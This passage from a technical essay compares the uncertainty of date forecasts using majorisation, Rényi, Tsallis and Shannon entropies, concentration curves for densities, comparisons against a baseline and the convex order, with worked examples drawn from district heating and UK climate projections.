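If two profiles cross, the forecasts are incomparable, because majorisation would keep one profile at or below the other at every order. The profiles of A and C cross at an order of about 6.2. C is less uncertain at every positive order below that, including order 1, which is Shannon entropy. A is less uncertain only at higher orders, where the entropy depends almost entirely on the probability of the most likely outcome. In Syrjänen's pair, the profile of (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) is flat at 1 bit, and the other forecast's profile crosses that level at an order of about 1.4. The ranking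 therefore reverses between orders 1 and 2, both of which are in common use.

Klimesh (2007), in *Inequalities that Collectively Completely Characterize the Catalytic Majorization Relation*, suggests plotting the scaled difference between the two curves and extending the plot to negative orders, where the least likely outcomes dominate. A plot cannot prove majorisation, because two curves can stay apart at every order even when neither forecast majorises the other.

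### When every Rényi entropy agrees

One forecast majorises another exactly when every sum of a convex function over the probabilities ranks the two the same way. Sums of powers of the probabilities can all agree even when neither forecast majorises the other. Each of these sums combines all the running totals, so a small disadvantage at one position can be outweighed by advantages at the others.

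Two more forecasts over four periods, D = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and E = (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10), show that one forecast can have lower Rényi entropy than another at every order without majorising it. D has the lower entropy at every order, for example 1.58 bits against 2.00 at order 0, 1.50 against 1.72 at order 1 and 1.00 against 1.32 as the order tends to infinity. But D does not majorise E, because two guesses have at best a 75% chance of including the right period under D and an 80% chance under E.

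Now add an unrelated question to both forecasts, such as whether a biased coin with a 60% chance of heads will land heads. Each combined forecast has eight outcomes, one for each period and side of the coin. Their running totals are:

| Likeliest outcomes counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D with the coin | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
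| E with the coin | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

D with the coin majorises E with the coin, even though D and E are incomparable without it. The coin is the same on both sides and has nothing to do with the milestone. By analogy with chemistry, physicists call the coin a catalyst and the relation between D and E catalytic majorisation, or trumping. Brandsen and colleagues showed that adding a die preserves an existing ranking, which is consistent with a die also creating a new one. The idea of a catalyst comes from quantum physics, where, as Klimesh recounts, Jonathan and Plenio showed that borrowing an extra entangled state and returning it unchanged can make an otherwise impossible conversion possible.

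Rényi entropies can't show whether a comparison needs a catalyst, because they are additive. The entropy of two independent questions together is the sum of their separate entropies, so the coin adds the same amount to D and E at each order and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If any catalyst works, every Rényi entropy must therefore rank the two forecasts the same way. Klimesh proved a converse. If two forecasts differ by more than relabelling and do not both contain zeros, a catalyst exists exactly when one has strictly lower entropy at every positive order and also passes similar tests at negative orders and at zero. The test at zero compares the sums of the logarithms of the probabilities. No catalyst exists for A and C, because their profiles cross.

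Whether catalytic majorisation should count as "less uncertain" depends on how the forecast is used. A planner who can prepare for two of the four periods is more likely to include the right one under E than under D, and an unrelated coin toss doesn't change that. Agreement between all the Rényi entropies would mislead such a planner.

Agreement among a few entropies doesn't prove that majorisation ranks two forecasts. *Majorization requires infinitely many second laws* considers families of measures that, like Shannon entropy, rise with every increase in uncertainty. With enough outcomes, no finite family of this kind is equivalent to majorisation, so any finite list of such entropies will agree on some pair of forecasts that majorisation leaves unranked. The result doesn't apply to the running totals, because some increases in uncertainty leave each total unchanged. For instance, moving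 a little probability from the third likeliest outcome to the fourth doesn't change the first two totals. For forecasts over four periods, comparing three running totals is enough to settle whether majorisation ranks them, which a dozen entropies could leave open.

Two forecasts with the same Shannon entropy can still differ in how often one guess, or two, would succeed. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2021) show in *Representing preorders with injective monotones* that with three or more outcomes, for every entropy value strictly between zero and the maximum, there is a pair of incomparable forecasts that both have that entropy.

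### What a measure means for a decision

Measures of uncertainty can look like arbitrary formulas, but many of them have a meaning in terms of what it costs not to know the outcome. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, consider someone who must choose an action before the outcome is known. The cost of uncertainty is the difference between two expected payoffs:

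cost = expected payoff if the outcome were known before acting − expected payoff of the best action without knowing it.

They call a measure valid if it equals this cost in some decision problem, and they show that every concave measure that is zero for certain forecasts is valid. A measure is concave if a mixture of two forecasts is at least as uncertain as the two forecasts are on average. This condition is reasonable because, if a coin toss decides which of two forecasts applies, someone who doesn't see the coin should be at least as uncertain, on average, as someone who does.

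In the simplest decision problem, a person names one outcome and loses one unit if it is wrong, so the smallest expected loss is one minus the largest probability. If the person must instead state a probability for every outcome and loses −log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome, the best policy is to state their true probabilities. The smallest expected loss is then Shannon entropy, as Grünwald and Dawid (2004) point out in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. A penalty based on squared errors in the stated probabilities gives the Tsallis entropy of order 2. If the person estimates a date and the penalty is the squared error, the smallest expected loss is the variance. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) defines a generalised entropy as the smallest expected loss, so each decision problem has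 its own entropy.

Some popular measures aren't concave, including the width of the 80% interval. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a milestone will come in 2028, and another gives 85% to 2028 and 15% to 2038. Their 80% intervals are zero and ten years wide, so a concave measure would have to give the average of the two forecasts at least five years. That average gives 92.5% to 2028, and its interval is zero years wide because the 7.5% for 2038 falls outside it. The width is a useful description, but it isn't the expected loss from uncertainty in any decision problem of this kind. Rényi entropy of infinite order isn't concave either, but it ranks forecasts the same way as one minus the largest probability, which is concave.

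Majorisation can also be described in terms of decisions: *p* majorises *q* exactly when the loss from uncertainty is no higher under *p* than under *q* in every symmetric problem. A problem is symmetric if, for every available action and every relabelling of the outcomes, there is an available action with the payoffs relabelled to match. The loss in such a problem is a symmetric concave function of the forecast, so transfers of probability from likelier to less likely outcomes can't lower it. The loss is therefore no higher under *p* if *p* majorises *q*. Conversely, guessing the outcome in *k* tries is a symmetric problem, and the loss is the chance of failing, which is one minus the *k*th running total. If this loss is no higher under *p* for every *k*, each of *p*'s running totals is at least as large as *q*'s, so *p* majorises *q*.

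Real decisions about dates are often not symmetric. A planner deciding whether to prepare for a milestone being reached by the end of 2030 needs only the merged, yes-or-no forecasts, and merging reverses the ranking of A and B. Suppose preparing is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 50%, which Frankel and Kamenica call a simple decision problem. With the stakes scaled to one unit, the cost of uncertainty is half the probability of the less likely answer, or 0.25 under A and 0.20 under B.

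### The case for Shannon entropy alone

Defenders of a single measure can point out that Shannon derived his entropy from three requirements in 1948. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities. Among forecasts that spread their probability evenly, it should grow with the number of outcomes. And it should give the same total whether a question is answered all at once or in stages, with each stage weighted by the probability of reaching it. For A, the first stage could be whether the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Half of the time a second question remains, about which later period it will be, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an entropy of about 1.30 bits. The total is 1 + ½ × 1.30, or 1.65 bits, which matches the entropy of the whole forecast. The Tsallis entropy of order 2 fails this requirement, because the stages give 0.50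 + ½ × 0.54 = 0.77 but the whole forecast gives 0.635.

In *A generalization of majorization that characterizes Shannon entropy*, Müller and Pastena (2015) prove that Shannon entropy is the only continuous measure with three properties on forecasts that give every outcome a nonzero probability, apart from a choice of units and a constant that depends on the number of outcomes. Symmetry requires the uncertainty to stay the same when the outcomes are reordered. Additivity requires the uncertainty of two independent questions to equal the sum of their separate uncertainties, and subadditivity requires the uncertainty of two linked questions to be no greater than that sum. Aczél and colleagues had earlier proved a slightly stronger version of this result.

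Tsallis and Rényi entropies of orders other than 1 each lack a property that Shannon entropy has. Tsallis entropies are not additive. At order 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.5, but two independent fair coins have 0.75, not 1. Rényi entropies are additive but can break subadditivity. Volodina and colleagues derive a formula that takes the chance of "yes" on each of two yes-or-no questions and gives the joint forecast with the highest Tsallis entropy of order 2. If both chances are 60%, that forecast gives 35% to two yeses, 15% to two noes and 25% to each mixed result. Independent questions would have 36%, 16% and 24%. At order 2, the linked questions therefore have slightly higher entropy than the independent ones, although a link is information about how the answers go together. Shannon entropy is never higher for linked questions than for independent ones with the same chances of "yes".

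Müller and Pastena extend catalytic majorisation by allowing the added side questions to become correlated with one another, as long as the probabilities for each question on its own stay the same. Three side questions are then always enough, and a forecast *p* ranks as less uncertain than *q* exactly when it has lower Shannon entropy and no more possible outcomes than *q* (leaving aside pairs that differ only by relabelling). By this criterion, C (1.47 bits) is less uncertain than A (1.65 bits).

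But the argument for a single ranking depends on assumptions that a reader of one forecast need not accept. Converting C into A uses up the independence of the side questions, which Müller and Pastena describe as a resource. That is natural in thermodynamics, where several physical systems can interact. A person who has one guess about when a milestone will arrive has no such resource, and will still be right more often under A than under C. Additivity and subadditivity also concern how uncertainty adds up over several questions, so they matter to someone totalling the uncertainty in a long questionnaire, and much less to someone comparing two answers to the same question. Even for the linked questions above, the linked and independent forecasts are incomparable under majorisation, because the independent one is better for a single guess and the linked one is better for three.

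Grünwald and Dawid's work supports the same reply. Shannon entropy is the right measure for problems that logarithmic loss clearly suits, such as designing short codes or betting for long-run growth, but a different loss leads to a different entropy. In Shannon entropy's favour, Hack and colleagues note that maximising it over a set of candidate forecasts never selects one that majorises a more uncertain candidate. However, it can miss other candidates that meet the same condition. Shannon entropy is a sensible default when a task requires one number, but a ranking that depends on it needs a reason connected to the task.

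### Two entropies and a heating network

Volodina and colleagues' study of district heating shows the disagreement in practice. A new residential area in Brunswick, Germany, could get its heat from a gas-fired plant that also generates electricity (option 1), from that plant and a heat pump that draws on waste heat from a data centre (option 2), or from the heat pump alone (option 3). A simulation of the energy system predicted each option's cost and carbon emissions under three scenarios. The penalty per tonne of emissions was €100 in the "green" scenario, €40 in the "neutral" one and zero in the "market" one. Demand and fuel prices also varied.

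For each option and scenario, the researchers scaled cost and emissions to the same range, estimated how the predictions were distributed and drew a concentration curve adapted to continuous quantities. They also calculated Shannon entropy and what amounts to the Tsallis entropy of order 2:

| Option | Shannon, green | Shannon, neutral | Shannon, market | Tsallis, green | Tsallis, neutral | Tsallis, market |
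|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gas plant | 7.45 | 7.28 | 6.60 | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| 2. Plant and heat pump | 6.49 | 6.62 | 6.80 | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| 3. Heat pump | 5.84 | 5.97 | 6.11 | 0.904 | 0.902 | 0.896 |

In the green and neutral scenarios, option 3 majorises option 2, which majorises option 1, so both entropies must rank the options in the same order. In the market scenario, option 3 still majorises the other two, but the curves of options 1 and 2 cross. Option 2 is then more uncertain by Shannon entropy (6.80 against 6.60), while option 1 is more uncertain by Tsallis entropy (0.931 against 0.928). This would be expected if option 2's predictions had a denser core but a longer tail, since Tsallis entropy of order 2 gives more weight to the dense part.

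The Tsallis gap is only 0.003, and the curves are estimates from simulated data, so a different smoothing method might change that ranking. An analyst who had calculated only one of the entropies would not have known that the choice of formula mattered. The curves show that it does, but not for option 3, which is the least uncertain in every scenario. It remained so when the researchers combined the scenarios with different weights, although options 1 and 2 became incomparable again once the market scenario carried 90% of the weight. Option 3 also had the highest costs and the lowest emissions, and Volodina and colleagues stress that the choice of heating system should depend on these as well as on uncertainty.

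## Majorisation for dates and other continuous quantities

Instead of giving probabilities for separate periods, many forecasters of dates draw a density, a curve over time whose height is the probability per year around each date. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the milestone arrives between them. Any exact moment has probability zero, so there is no list of outcome probabilities to sort. The solution is to sort the heights of the curve. Joe (1993), in *Generalized Majorization Orderings and Applications*, traces this approach to a 1929 paper by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya.

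### Re-sorting a density

Suppose a milestone is certain to arrive within ten years, and its probability density *t* years from now is 0.012*t*²(1 − *t*/10) per year. This is a beta distribution stretched over a decade, with the same shape that Volodina and colleagues use as their first example. The density rises slowly from zero, peaks at 0.178 per year after six years and eight months, and then drops quickly.

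To re-sort it, draw a horizontal line at some height and measure for how long the density stays above the line. At a height of 0.15 this is from 5.0 to 8.1 years from now, a stretch of 3.1 years. The decreasing rearrangement is a new curve that has the height 0.15 at 3.1 years. Lower lines give more of its points:

| Height of the cut (per year) | Density is higher between | Length (years) | Probability in that stretch |
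|---|---|---|---|
| 0.150 | 5.0 and 8.1 years | 3.1 | 52% |
| 0.115 | 4.0 and 8.7 years | 4.7 | 74% |
| 0.038 | 2.0 and 9.7 years | 7.7 | 97% |
| 0 | 0 and 10 years | 10.0 | 100% |

The new curve starts at 0.178 and falls to zero at ten years. It lies within any given range of heights for the same total time as the old curve, so the area under it is still one. Plotting the last column against the length gives the concentration curve, which shows the most probability that any set of dates with a given total length can hold. In this example, that probability is *z*(8 + (4 − 3*z*²)^(3/2))/9, where *z* is the length as a fraction of the decade, so the most probable five years hold 77%.

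When a density has several peaks, the part above a cut may consist of separate stretches, and only their combined length affects the comparison. *A Reverse Entropy Power Inequality for I.I.D. Log-Concave Random Variables* (Fu and Li, 2025) gives an example in which one flat block of length two has the same rearrangement as two flat blocks of length one with a gap between them. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over 2028 and 2029 therefore ties with one that spreads it evenly over 2028 and 2040. Orders based on the gaps between quantiles would distinguish the two. For a density with a single peak, the most probable set of any given length is an interval, so a planner can read from the concentration curve how much probability the most probable window of one, two or five years contains.

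### Curves and slices

One density majorises another if its concentration curve is at least as high at every length. Writing *K* for the curve, *f* majorises *g* if

*K*_f(*z*) ≥ *K*_g(*z*) for every *z* > 0.

The same comparison works with the axes swapped. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (Clémençon and Thomas, 2017) plots the smallest total length that can hold each level of probability, as part of a method for ranking unusual observations. A lower curve then means a more concentrated distribution.

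An equivalent test, the slice condition, avoids sorting altogether. It requires

∫ (*f*(*x*) − *c*)₊ d*x* ≥ ∫ (*g*(*x*) − *c*)₊ d*x* for every *c* > 0,

where the subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. Each side is the area of the part of the density that sticks out above a cut at height *c*. For lists of outcomes, the corresponding quantity was the excess over a threshold.

The excess has a meaning for decisions, because it is also the largest value of

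probability of a set of dates − *c* × length of the set.

*On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves* (Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon, 2015) defines its excess-mass curve this way. A planner who pays *c* for each year of readiness, and gains one unit if the milestone arrives while they are ready, does best by being ready whenever the density exceeds *c*. The excess is the expected profit from this plan. So one forecast majorises another exactly when it gives at least as much expected profit at every price.

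The convex-function condition carries over, with an integral in place of the sum. On an unlimited time axis, the convex function must equal zero at zero, as Joe specifies, because otherwise the endless stretch with almost no density would dominate the integral.

### Exponential and normal forecasts

Suppose the chance that a milestone arrives in the next month, if it hasn't arrived yet, is always the same. The waiting time is then exponential. Volodina and colleagues use exponential distributions with means of 1 and 2, which have the densities exp(−*z*) and ½ exp(−*z*/2). Both fall from the start, so re-sorting leaves them unchanged, and their concentration curves are

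*K*₁(*z*) = 1 − exp(−*z*) and *K*₂(*z*) = 1 − exp(−*z*/2).

With *z* in years, the first curve is higher at every positive length, so the forecast with a mean of one year majorises the other. The gap between the curves is widest where the two densities cross, at 2 ln 2 or about 1.39 years, when the first curve is at 75% and the second is at 50%.

The slices give the same answer. With a mean of *m* years, the density stays above a cut at *c* for *m* ln(1/(*cm*)) years, and the excess is

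1 − *cm* + *cm* ln(*cm*)

if *cm* is less than one, and zero otherwise. As *m* grows, this expression changes at the rate *c* ln(*cm*), which is negative, so a longer mean wait always leaves less excess. At a cut of 0.25 per year the excess is 0.40 for a mean of one year and 0.15 for a mean of two. Above 0.5 per year the second forecast has none.

Shannon entropy gives the same ordering, as it must. For a density it is ∫ *f* log₂(1/*f*) d*x*, which is 1.44 and 2.44 bits for the two forecasts. These values mean less on their own than the entropy of a list does, because they depend on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years would add about 3.6 bits to both, and a forecast spread evenly over half a year has an entropy of −1 bit when the unit is a year. Only the difference between two forecasts' entropies stays the same when the unit changes.

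The date when the wait begins does not affect the ordering. Someone who rules out any arrival before 2040 and expects a mean wait of one year after that is less uncertain, under this ordering, than someone who expects a mean wait of two years from today.

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the shortest stretch that holds a probability α is centred on the mean and has the length

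2σ Φ⁻¹((1 + α)/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Clémençon and Thomas give the version for σ = 1. Half of the probability fits into 1.35σ and 80% into 2.56σ. All these lengths are proportional to σ, so of two normal forecasts the one with the smaller σ majorises the other, wherever their means lie. Hickey (1984), in *Continuous majorisation and randomness*, studied how randomness in this sense depends on the parameters of the normal, gamma and other families.

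Forecasts from different families of distributions often can't be ranked. For example, an exponential forecast with a mean wait of five years and a normal forecast with a standard deviation of three years are incomparable. The best one-year window holds 18% of the probability under the exponential forecast and 13% under the normal one, but the best twelve-year window holds 91% under the exponential and 95% under the normal. A normal forecast majorises an exponential one only if its standard deviation is at most about 0.4 times the exponential mean. An exponential forecast never majorises a normal one, because the exponential always has the longer tail.

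### Several quantities at once

A forecast might cover both the date of a milestone and its cost. The density is then a surface over a plane, and a horizontal cut picks out the region where the surface is higher than the cut. We plot the height of the cut against the area of that region, or its volume if there are more than two quantities. This gives a decreasing curve over a single axis, as before. Joe (1987), in *Majorization, Randomness and Dependence for Multivariate Distributions*, applied majorisation to such densities and interpreted it as an ordering of randomness.

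For two independent normal quantities with the same σ, the region where the joint density is above a cut is a disc. A disc of area *z* centred on the mean has probability 1 − exp(−*z*/(2πσ²)), which is the concentration curve of an exponential waiting time with mean 2πσ². Volodina and colleagues compare two such forecasts, with variances of 1 and 3. This is equivalent to comparing exponential waiting times with means of 2π and 6π, so the forecast with the smaller variance majorises the other.

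They also compare forecasts of different numbers of quantities. For standard normal and standard exponential distributions, one quantity majorises two, two majorise three, and so on, so they conclude that adding variables increases uncertainty. But this compares lengths with areas, so the result depends on the units. If dates have a standard deviation of one year and are counted in decades, σ is 0.1. The most probable interval of 0.1 decades then holds 38% of the probability for one date, while the most probable region of 0.1 square decades holds 80% for two, so one date no longer majorises two as it did in years. Two forecasts of the same quantities don't have this problem, since a change of units multiplies all areas by the same factor.

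### Years or logarithms of years

Stretching the axis unevenly is more serious than changing its units. Volodina and colleagues prove that a transformation that doesn't stretch the axis anywhere cannot make a forecast more uncertain. But if two forecasts occupy different parts of the axis, the transformation may compress one much more than the other.

Suppose one forecaster spreads probability evenly between 1 and 3 years from now, and another spreads it evenly between 10 and 15 years from now. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the doubling from 1 to 2 years covers the same distance as the doubling from 10 to 20.

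| | 1 to 3 years from now | 10 to 15 years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Length in years | 2 | 5 |
| Density per year | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Length in doublings | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| Density per doubling | 0.35 to 1.04 | 1.39 to 2.08 |

The nearer forecast majorises the later one when time is measured in years. The order reverses when the same forecasts are expressed in doublings, because all of the later forecast's probability then lies within a length that can hold only half of the nearer forecast's.

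Comparing the uncertainty of two forecasts therefore requires choosing a reference scale. A scale in years suits a planner who pays for each year of readiness. A scale in doublings suits someone who expects larger errors for more distant events, and who considers two years a large error for something due next year but a small one for something due in 2045.

A logarithmic scale for dates also needs a starting point, which is usually the present and therefore changes over time. A forecast spread evenly from the start of 2030 to the end of 2033 covers 1.22 doublings when measured from the start of 2027, and 2.32 when measured from the start of 2029. A forecaster's uncertainty on this scale therefore rises as time passes, even if the forecast stays the same.

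Lists of periods also have a reference scale, even if it is unstated. Counting each four-year period as one outcome treats equal numbers of years as equal. When both forecasters split only their first period into single years, A no longer majorised B because one year then counted as much as four. If the periods are measured in years instead, the even split leaves the densities in the first period unchanged, at 0.125 per year for A and 0.10 for B, and A still majorises B.

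### Majorisation relative to a baseline

A more general definition puts the choice of scale in the open. Choose a baseline density *q* that is positive everywhere. Cut the ratio *f*/*q* instead of *f*, and measure the set above the cut by its baseline probability instead of its length. Then *f* majorises *g* relative to *q* if

∫ (*f* − *zq*)₊ d*x* ≥ ∫ (*g* − *zq*)₊ d*x* for every *z* ≥ 0.

Upadhyaya, Van Herstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Majorization theory for quasiprobabilities*, prove that this is equivalent to conditions on curves, on convex functions and on random reshuffling that does not raise the baseline anywhere. Their theorem also covers functions from quantum physics that can be negative. Setting *q* = 1 everywhere gives ordinary majorisation, and multiplying *q* by a constant changes nothing.

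Stretching the axis changes *f* and *q* by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. The comparison therefore depends on *q* but not on the axis. A *q* that is constant in years gives the same comparison as an axis in years, and a *q* proportional to 1/*t* gives the same comparison as a logarithmic axis. In the 1993 paper, Joe uses the 1/*t* baseline for an unknown scale parameter, where statisticians often treat it as the neutral starting point.

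The baseline itself is the most uncertain forecast in this order, so the order measures how far a forecast departs from it. Suppose that B was last year's consensus and serves as the baseline for A and C. C's second period has the highest ratio to the baseline, 0.45/0.30 or 1.5, so it comes first in C's sorted list. For A, the first period comes first, with a ratio of 1.25. The resulting curves give the most probability that each forecast can fit into a given amount of baseline probability (splitting periods where necessary):

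| Baseline probability covered | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

C majorises A relative to B, although neither C nor A majorises the other when they are compared as plain lists. C has therefore moved further from the consensus than A by every measure that respects the order relative to B.

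Upadhyaya and colleagues show how strongly the baseline can affect the result by comparing quantum states of light that have a fixed number of photons. Under ordinary majorisation, all these states are incomparable. With the vacuum as the baseline, each of the first few states majorises the one with one photon fewer. Some of these rankings disappear when the baseline is a thermal state.

A baseline can also be used to complete a partial forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives only the probability of each period. Joe shows that, of all the distributions that match those probabilities, the one closest to the baseline spreads the probability within each period in proportion to the baseline. It is closest under the whole order, so there is no need to choose a distance formula. With a constant baseline, this gives the even spread within periods that the 80% intervals of A, B and C relied on, which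 is the most uncertain way to complete such a forecast.

### Estimating the curve from simulated dates

Some forecasts exist only as simulation output, perhaps a few thousand arrival dates, with no formula for the density. Volodina and colleagues first estimate the density with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each simulated point and adds the bumps up. They then scatter points uniformly over a region of known volume. For each of many density heights, they find the share of scattered points where the estimated density is above that height and multiply it by the region's volume. Plotting the heights against these volumes gives the decreasing rearrangement, and the cumulative area under it gives the concentration curve. The total area usually falls slightly short of one because of rounding in the integration, so they rescale it.

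They tried this on 200 draws from a pair of independent standard normal quantities, with 2,500 points scattered over a square of side 10. The estimated curve nearly matched the exact one. However, the smallest region that holds half of the probability covers only about 4.4 of the 100 square units, so only about 109 of the scattered points fall in it. If those points are random, that count typically varies by about 10, and two estimated curves that differ by less than this may cross by chance. For a single date, a fine grid can replace the scattered points and remove that source of error.

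The bandwidth, which is the width of the bumps, also affects how uncertain a forecast looks. Smoothing averages shifted copies of a density, which can't reduce uncertainty, so wide bumps make a forecast look more uncertain than it is. If the bumps are normal and their standard deviation is half the forecast's, a normal forecast comes out about 12% too wide. Very narrow bumps make a forecast look less uncertain than it is, because they turn each simulated date into a separate peak. If software picks a different bandwidth for each forecast, as automatic methods do, a ranking may partly reflect the smoothing. Repeating the comparison with several bandwidths is an easy way to check this.

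As the number of quantities grows, the data become sparser and the volumes harder to measure. Clémençon and Thomas warn that estimating a density first causes serious computational problems even in a moderate number of dimensions.

Even in one dimension, the curve is hard to estimate where the tails are thin. Out of 1,000 simulated dates, only ten make up the last 1% of probability, and they may lie decades apart. A few stray dates can therefore make two curves cross, which turns a ranked pair of forecasts into an incomparable one. Clémençon and Thomas prove that their estimated curve converges to the true one only up to some probability level below one.

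Slices are easier to estimate than lengths. A set on which the density exceeds *c* can't be longer than 1/*c* years, because its probability would then exceed 1, so the far tail has little effect on any cut well above zero. Goix and colleagues studied rules that learn to rank observations from *n* data points. They proved an error bound proportional to *n* to the power −1/2 for the version based on slices, even for distributions with unlimited range. The known bounds for the version based on lengths were proportional to *n* to the power −1/4 and held only with the tail left out or absent. With 10,000 points and ignoring constants, the bound is 1/100 for slices and 1/10 for lengths.

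An analyst can also put a confidence band around each curve. Clémençon and Thomas recommend drawing new samples from a smoothed version of the data, recalculating the curve each time and seeing how far it moves. Resampling the raw data is simpler but approximates the error less well. Their method takes the ranking of outcomes by density as given, so the band doesn't include errors in that ranking. If two curves cross only where their bands overlap, the analyst can't tell from the data whether the forecasts are comparable.

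### The UK climate projections

Volodina and colleagues applied a simpler method, without kernel density estimation, to the UK climate projections of 2018. These cover four greenhouse gas scenarios, called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), from RCP2.6 (lowest concentrations) to RCP8.5 (highest). For each scenario, many model runs predict the warming and the percentage change in rainfall from 1981–2010 to 2050–2079.

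The researchers divided the temperature changes into five categories and the rainfall changes into four, which gives twenty bins. They took the share of runs in each bin as its probability, sorted the shares from largest to smallest and plotted the running total. The curve for RCP2.6 is the highest of the four throughout, and the curve for RCP8.5 is the lowest. RCP2.6 is therefore the least uncertain scenario and RCP8.5 the most uncertain by any Schur-concave measure.

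The weak point of this comparison is the choice of bins. Each bin counts as one outcome, so different boundaries could make the curves cross. The scale also matters, because if the spread of predicted warming grows in proportion to the warming itself, much of the ranking might vanish on a logarithmic temperature scale. The curves describe only the uncertainty within each scenario, and don't show which scenario is more likely.

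### Probability on "never"

Many forecasters of dates leave some probability for "never" or for everything after a final year. These outcomes have no definite length in years, so anyone comparing such forecasts has to assign them one. Suppose one forecaster spreads 80% evenly over the next ten years and gives 20% to "never", while another spreads everything evenly over the next twenty years. If "never" counts as *w* years and *w* is 10 or less, the first forecast majorises the second. If *w* is larger, neither majorises the other, because the first forecast puts more probability on its likeliest ten years (80% against 50%) but needs more than twenty years' worth of outcomes to hold all its probability, while the second needs only twenty.

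If "never" has zero weight, like a single point, its probability comes first in the sorted order, and a forecast that gives it less probability can't majorise one that gives it more. If "never" has infinite weight, like an endless stretch of time, its probability doesn't enter the curve at any finite length, and a forecast that gives it more probability can't majorise one that gives it less. The weight is irrelevant only if both forecasters give "never" the same probability, because "never" then adds the same excess to both sides at every cut.

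Forecasting sites face the same problem when they score predictions. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site collects no density outside a question's range, only the total probability beyond each bound, which it scores like a yes-or-no question. For ranges with one open end, an older version of the page sets the baseline at 95% spread evenly over the range and 5% beyond it. If Metaculus applied this to a question with a twenty-year range, everything after the twentieth year would get about as much weight as one year inside the range. That may work for scoring, but as a baseline for majorisation it would make 20% on "later or never" look like a sharp prediction. An analyst with no good reason to choose a particular weight for the outcomes beyond the range can try widely different weights and report where the verdict changes.

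Another approach is to ask whether the milestone will arrive and, separately, when it will arrive if it does. Majorisation can always rank forecasts for the yes-or-no question, and the date forecasts no longer include "never". In the example, the first forecaster is more uncertain than the second about whether the milestone will arrive, but less uncertain about when.

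## Orders that take the distance between outcomes into account

Because majorisation ignores where outcomes lie, it can rank two forecasts of a date in the opposite order to their variances. This happens in the six-outcome example from Dubois and Hüllermeier mentioned earlier. Let the outcomes be the years 2031 to 2036, and call the two forecasts Middle and Ends:

| Forecast | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 |
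|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ends | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The running totals are 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 for Middle and 0.30, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95 for Ends, so Ends majorises Middle. Every Schur-concave measure of uncertainty is therefore no higher for Ends than for Middle. Yet the variance of Ends is 4.45 squared years, against 1.65 for Middle. If someone must name one year and their loss is proportional to the error, the best choice under either forecast is 2033 or 2034. The average error of that choice is 1.1 years if Middle is right and 2.0 years if Ends is right.

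### For and against ignoring distance

Distance has no meaning for outcomes such as companies, and even where it is meaningful, units can be a reason to leave it out. The variance of a date forecast is in squared years and that of a cost forecast is in squared dollars, so the two variances can't be compared. If both forecasts are lists of six outcomes, we can still compare their running totals. Dubois and Hüllermeier dropped distance for a similar reason. Intervals around a centre require a number line, but we can pick out the set of outcomes whose probability exceeds some threshold from any list.

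Syrjänen argues that sharpness is a property of the forecast alone and should therefore depend only on the probabilities. When the outcomes are dates, the dates are part of the forecast too, so this argument doesn't settle whether sharpness should also depend on the distances between them. Syrjänen accepts that the requirement doesn't suit measures of spatial spread, and treats the two kinds of measure as complementary.

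The main reason to count the distance between dates is that larger errors usually do more harm, but there are exceptions. For example, a planner who can pay to be ready in any two years would choose 2031 and 2036 under Ends and have a 60% chance of being ready, compared with 50% at best under Middle. If the two years have to be consecutive, the best chance is 50% under Middle and 45% under Ends.

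Majorisation and variance can disagree even when both forecasts have a single peak. Eberl, Klar and Suárez-Llorens (2025), in *An easily verifiable dispersion order for discrete distributions*, compare (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) with (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) on the outcomes 0, 1 and 2. The first majorises the second, so it counts as less uncertain under majorisation. But its peak is at the edge, with a fifth of the probability two steps away, and its average distance from the mean is 0.72, against 0.54 for the second. Its standard deviation is also larger.

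### The convex order

Economists faced a similar problem when they compared investments. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when one uncertain quantity is more variable than another. They proved that three natural answers define the same order:

- The more variable quantity is distributed like the other plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever the value it is added to.
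- Everyone who is averse to risk prefers the less variable quantity.
- A series of mean-preserving spreads turns the less variable quantity into the more variable one, at least to any desired degree of approximation.

A mean-preserving spread moves some probability from one date to an earlier one, and some from a later date to an even later one, in amounts that leave the mean unchanged. Two spreads turn Middle into Ends. One moves 0.20 from 2033 to 2031 and 0.20 from 2034 to 2036. The other moves 0.05 from 2032 to 2031 and 0.05 from 2035 to 2036. Ends is therefore more uncertain than Middle in this order, whereas majorisation ranks Middle as more uncertain. *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) gives a direct method for constructing a series of such spreads when there are finitely many outcomes.

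The modern name is the convex order. As *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026) defines it, *X* is below *Y* if the two have the same mean and

E[φ(*X*)] ≤ E[φ(*Y*)] for every convex function φ,

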